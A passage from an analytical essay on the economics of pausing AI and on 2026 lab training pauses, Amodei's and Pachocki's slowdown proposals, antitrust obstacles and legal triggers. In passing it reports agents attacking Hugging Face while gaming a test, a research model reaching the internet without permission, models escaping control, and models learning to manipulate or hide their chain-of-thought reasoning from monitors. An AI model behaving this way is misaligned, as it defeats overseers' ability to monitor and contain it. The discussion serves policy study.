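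Most of these calculations assume that one decision-maker can set the launch date. Bostrom accepts that nobody has such control and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving AI development into military programmes.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers whether greater wealth could justify the gamble. In Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, a single planner decides how many years to run an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a constant yearly chance of ending humanity. The planner should stop when

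value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk of extinction.

The left side rises as people get richer, because they value extra money less and staying alive more. It is about 6 in the United States today, since Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the right side is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the left side reaches 10.

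How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the planner continues for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33 percent. If well-being has a fixed ceiling, the planner in Jones's main example stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side is only 5 and the planner shouldn't start.

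Jones says he made up the figures of 1 and 2 percent. Since nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell them apart, the model can't settle whether to proceed. It is more useful for showing what kind of benefit could justify a large risk. If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth is a poor reason to risk extinction. Longer lives are a better reason, because people would be risking lives to save lives. Jones and Bostrom agree on this point.

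In this model, the planner has no rivals, everyone obeys the order to stop, and waiting doesn't make the AI any safer. The main calculation also gives everyone the same income, although Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk for higher living standards. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses, and in August 2025 reported an error in the code. This changed the advice, as the corrected version showed that pausing was best in some cases. Jones (2025) lists a later paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk, a choice that the original model leaves out.

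### Gradual adoption when harm is irreversible

Some harms from AI would leave people alive but be impossible to undo. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

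A sector should adopt the technology once

yearly gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to go back × loss if it can't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sector would gain $10 million a year by adopting a new technology. If the technology caused a disaster, the sector would have a 50 percent chance of being stuck with it and losing $500 million. People think there is a 50 percent chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of disaster this year is therefore 5 percent and the expected loss is $12.5 million, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever happen. After four such years, that chance has fallen from 50 percent to just under 40 percent and the expected loss to $9.9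 million, so the sector should adopt.

The safest sectors therefore adopt the technology first and the most dangerous last. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in the new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie in the future.

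Private companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. For instance, a social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct this in the model. Where such taxes are impractical, the government can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The EU's AI Act similarly puts its heaviest duties on particular uses.

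This argument supports adopting AI gradually, not halting its development. The model leaves out foreign competition and assumes the government can enforce any tax or ban. It adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, so a bank's profit can cancel out a pupil's poorer education. It also assumes that people learn about the dangers at the same rate however little they use AI. Gans (2024) questions this last assumption, because if regulators learn mainly by watching AI in use, faster adoption can be better. Problems then come to light sooner, which helps most where people can still reverse the adoption.

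### Whose lives count

Better data could settle some of these disagreements, such as how quickly research is making AI safer, but not whether people who don't yet exist should count. The choice between going ahead and waiting therefore rests partly on a moral premise. Someone who counts only living people and expects AI to end ageing has a strong reason to hurry, while someone who also counts a billion years of later generations should wait for as long as research keeps reducing the risk appreciably.

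Readers argued about this premise in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another replied that few people behave as though the distant future matters much to them, and cited a survey whose participants, when asked in the simplest way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom answered that he considers the person-affecting view only one element of a more plausible ethics. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but such qualifications are easily lost. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed a summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*).

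The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. In *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026), he argues that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom's comparison with surgery strengthens the case for consent, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would probably lengthen their life.

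A majority's consent wouldn't make the gamble of launching AI early fair to everyone. Germany's ethics commission on driverless cars would consider trading some lives for others only if the policy lowered everyone's risk equally. A hasty launch fails that test because an 80-year-old gains far more from it than a 20-year-old. Expected-value calculations also count a death from cancer during a pause the same as a death that a company's AI causes. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and on that view a company needs a stronger justification for launching a dangerous system than a government needs for delaying a helpful one.

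Both of Bostrom's premises also have consequences that few people would accept. If all future generations count equally, a one-in-a-billion cut in risk could justify a delay even if 60 million people whom AI might have saved die in the meantime. If only living people count and research can't reduce the risk, launching is the better choice in Bostrom's basic model even with a 95 percent chance that everyone dies. Anyone who rejects both conclusions has reason to doubt that expected value alone should decide the matter.

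Defenders of expected value can rightly reply that refusing to calculate doesn't remove the trade-off, because people die during a pause whether or not anyone counts them. But the calculation requires more precision than anyone has. In the simplest example, the decision depends on whether a year of research cuts the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points, while experts' estimates of the risk itself differ by tens of points. The calculation is more useful as a reason to ask people who propose a pause to estimate how much safer it would make AI and explain how anyone could tell.

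## The training pauses and slowdown plans of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training for some weeks, and their leaders asked governments for measures that would slow the whole industry. Neither company supports a general halt. Both say a slower pace would allow more time for safety work, so their plans also depend on how much safer that time would make AI and who could judge the improvement.

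### A warning in June and a petition in July

The main reason they gave was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, presented evidence from inside the company. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems. Anthropic also regularly tests how much Claude can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in eleven months. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

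Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models for a better next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, as judged by another Claude model. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, and that Anthropic expected to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They thought a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly just change who was in front. They also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They didn't propose answers, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving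 itself. Critics aren’t convinced* called the company "short on specifics". The following week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

Altman called the July break-in at Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

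The statement asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People could therefore sign it without believing that a slowdown was already needed. Some went further, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that companies must coordinate to slow down. A week later, the congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement and asked for mandatory rules (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

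### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several overlapping pauses. Right after the break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

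It made sense to stop at that stage, because a model that learns from rewards may find unintended ways to earn them, and it often has tools and network access while it learns. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to score better on a test.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also held off on much of the work on Astra, a model it thought might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. OpenAI would resume this work only once it judged its new isolation and monitoring good enough.

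The new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff are then supposed to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but a fast agent could do a lot of damage in an hour. Monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. A competitor that spends $500 million on such use could save about $100 million by not monitoring it, which is a reason to require monitoring by law.

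OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Somebody still has to notice the problem and give that order. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that the pause came at "a real competitive cost", but The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that they named no outside verifier.

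### What Anthropic delayed

In August Anthropic still argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

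Customers kept their access to existing models (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026), and Anthropic's other research and development continued (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). The company also said it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it had better systems for detecting misuse, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026).

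| | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Risky runs of frontier models, then two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest ones | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | The start of pretraining for the next frontier model |
| What continued | Smaller runs and existing products | Existing products | Other research and existing products |
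| What ends it | OpenAI's approval of its new safeguards | OpenAI's decision to resume | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress, in January or later |
| Who can check | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic and, in principle, its embedded evaluators |

Anthropic's delay is the easiest of these to check, because outside evaluators with access to the company should be able to see whether a large training run has begun. But only Anthropic decides whether it has made enough progress to resume.

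Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At that speed, a year with six completely idle weeks would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate (46 × 2). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although investors may have been reacting to something else.

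### How Amodei puts slowing inside regulation

Amodei had opposed slowing down in earlier years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

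Amodei also answers the old question of what developers would do during a pause. The models of 2023 couldn't deceive people or act on their own in any significant way, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. But he doesn't estimate the size of the reduction or say what result would show that the time had been enough.

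His September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's, while keeping export controls on AI chips. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

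In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It has five parts, which Parekh summarises:

1. A developer must assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers must test models, with the power to block both their release and their training.
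3. Evaluators with employee-like access must work inside the companies.
4. A developer must wait, for 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Nobody may train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The second, fourth and fifth parts could each pause one model, or one use of it, while other work went on. Amodei still writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gives the familiar reasons that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first, and he believes developers can build it safely.

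Sanders and Casar's bill would by default stop work on the largest systems until a regulator was ready, whereas Amodei's outline would let work continue unless a tester, a waiting period or a threshold stopped it. A shortage of staff at the regulator could therefore prolong the pause under the bill, but might weaken the checks in the outline. If no developer could meet the safety condition in the fifth part of the outline, however, it too would effectively halt work on the most capable models.

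### How much a speed limit would slow things down

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the fourth part as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it immediately.

The 14-day wait loses less than 14 days of progress, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days loses *w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days of progress at the new speed. When *k* is 2, a 14-day wait loses 7 days and a 90-day wait loses 45. When *k* is 1.1, the same waits lose about 1 day and 8 days. The rule therefore slows development most when each model speeds up research the most, which is when Amodei wants development to slow.

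Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promise so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. If each doubled the speed of research, Anthropic's waits would delay development by 6 × 7 = 42 days in all, and the waits Amodei proposes for the law would delay it by 180 to 270 days. Even the legal waits would then fall short of the extra year or two he hopes for, unless other parts of the law also slowed development.

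The rule would also need a workable way to distinguish safety research from capability research. Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been intertwined with overall progress in AI. A developer could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work, often honestly, and an inspector would have to understand each project to dispute that description.

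### Pachocki's common limits

In the same essay, published six days before Amodei's September plan, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety requirements, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He was particularly worried about chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI relies heavily on this method, but it is becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating their own reasoning or at working without writing it down.

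On 22 November Pachocki proposed a way to decide where to slow down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies usually report its logarithm, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower score is better.

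OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37 percent (e^−0.99) to 47 percent (e^−0.76). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, a probability of about 50 percent, but he doesn't know what they will be.

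He proposes that developers commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They wouldn't cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and they would then set another limit further on. This is a pause with a condition for ending it. The condition is more definite than "broad scientific consensus", though somebody would still have to decide whether a new monitoring method was good enough.

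Perplexity has a clear advantage over the computing thresholds in existing laws because it reflects gains from more efficient training. But companies can't yet compare their scores. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the score for each token. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, with a total score of 12. If one divides the line into 12 tokens and the other into 16, they score 1.0 and 0.75 per token. That difference is as large as all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-3.5 to models that solve open problems. Scoring by character would fix this, but the scores still wouldn't be comparable because each company tests on its own private code.

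Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the more serious objection on 4 December that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The Rupture Brief reports that in Kaplan's own figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, near 0.904, but because of later training, o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability and GPT-4o scores 127.

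Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could include a second limit that covers reinforcement learning, which the companies would need. They would also need an outside evaluator to keep a secret set of test texts and score every company's models on it. Otherwise each company would measure its own compliance on its own code.

### Who objects, and why

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but disputes who should control the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. This is a strong objection to the voluntary measures, which Anthropic can drop whenever it likes. It is weaker against the November outline, which would give public agencies, or testers they license, the power to block a model. But a company in the lead also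 gains if the law makes catching up harder, so legislators shouldn't let that company choose the thresholds.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train these models, dissented from the September plan, according to Parekh. He had already disagreed with Amodei in 2025, when he argued that safe development happens in the open and that a company shouldn't build AI in "a dark room" and then tell people it is safe. Embedded evaluators would partly address that complaint by placing outsiders inside the company. Mark Zuckerberg has a different objection. He said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that the greater risk was to build too slowly and miss superintelligence. A company run on this view is unlikely to slow down unless a law requires it to.

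President Trump's officials have generally argued that the United States must win the race, and Parekh reports that Washington dismissed Amodei's plan as a hoax. Supporters of self-regulation, which the Cato Institute tends to favour, can point out that both companies stopped some of their training without a law requiring it. However, OpenAI did so only after its models had escaped its control, and each company set its own conditions for starting again.

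Chinese officials have a different reason to distrust the plan. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Amodei's plan would have democracies coordinate among themselves and keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety. If the United States and China both slowed down under those terms, the American lead would last longer. MIRI's draft treaty was more attractive to China in this respect because it gave both governments a veto. Amodei could reply that China also benefits if nobody loses control of an AI system, but a government that doubts the danger won't give up much to prevent that.

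Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. "You need to stop the car!" he writes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's strategy of staying in the lead to set a good example, because this encourages others to race too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", but supports the federal law Amodei wants, which would let states go further and leave companies liable for harm.

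Häggström's comparison is persuasive only if the edge is close and the driver can learn nothing while moving. Amodei believes developers learn how to make AI safer by studying each new model. But his own evidence partly supports the critics, because he thinks agents capable of catastrophic damage could be 6 to 12 months away, and his company has delayed for six weeks so far.

### Why competitors may need permission to slow down

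American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. If two bakeries agree to bake less bread, customers pay more. An agreement between AI companies to delay better models could look much the same to a judge.

Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that an association can't defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would have to explain why their case was different.

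On 3 September, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called on AI companies to coordinate their pace, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

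The subscribers will probably have trouble proving an agreement. Several executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of one, and METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic, at least, was speeding up. American law also generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, as the signers of the July statement did. A delay that one company decides on alone, like Anthropic's, isn't an agreement. Pachocki's common limits carry the most legal risk, because developers would promise one another not to build better products until they had met a condition.

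The problem has at least three possible solutions. Legislators could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but companies might use the exemption to discuss prices or keep out competitors. Regulators could instead explain in advance which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance. The simplest solution is a law that orders every developer to meet the same limits, because companies then wouldn't need to make agreements with each other. Amodei's outline would work this way.

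It is unclear whether the US government could act without a new law. The AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks the government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down. A reader of its blog replied that no existing law allows this. The group has a reasonable case that officials could impose a slowdown in practice, but it would need to name the statute that authorizes one before a company had reason to obey.

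### What governments have done so far

In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, and it depends on each side choosing to call. But it could keep one government from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack. It also gives officials a reason to agree on what counts as an incident, and any joint limit would require the same agreement.

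On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

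The compact's independent checks could become an international version of Amodei's embedded evaluators. But neither proposal includes a limit on capability or a rule for when development would have to slow. Both also need the support of governments that have so far disagreed about whether to slow down.

### What a legal trigger would have to measure

A law that slows AI only in certain circumstances has to define those circumstances. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposal that OpenAI published in June and found that most of the necessary measurements, thresholds and assessors did not yet exist.

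For recursive self-improvement, the most relevant quantity is how much AI speeds up AI research, but its value depends on how it is measured. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that an AI model let them produce about four times as much. METR later estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. Both could be right. Suppose staff time makes up two-thirds of a project and waiting for computers makes up the rest. If AI makes the staff four times as fast, the project takes 1/3 + (2/3) / 4 = 1/2 as long, so it moves twice as fast. A law that applied when AI "triples the speed of research" would cover Anthropic by the first measure but not by the second.

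A company could also influence the result, since it chooses how to organise its research and what records to keep. This is a good reason to put evaluators inside companies before setting any threshold. They could compare projects done with and without the newest model, and would notice if staff began to describe capability research as something else.

Incidents are easier to establish than research speed, and both of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident. A law could require a company to stop a type of training whenever a model reaches the internet without permission, and allow the training to resume once an outside evaluator has confirmed the repair. But this trigger works only after something has gone wrong, and it gives companies a reason to avoid looking for incidents. The law would need to protect whistleblowers and penalize hiding an incident much more heavily than having one.

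Amodei's fifth part also requires a measure of safety, because it would block a model whose capabilities had grown faster than its safeguards. Nobody has a reliable measure, as METR's review of Anthropic showed, and Pachocki expects current ways of auditing alignment to degrade further as models improve. Without one, the law's effect will depend largely on who has the burden of proof. The law could stop frontier training for years if a developer has to prove that its model is safe, as OpenAI's staff must do within 30 minutes of an alert, but it may never stop anything if the regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous.
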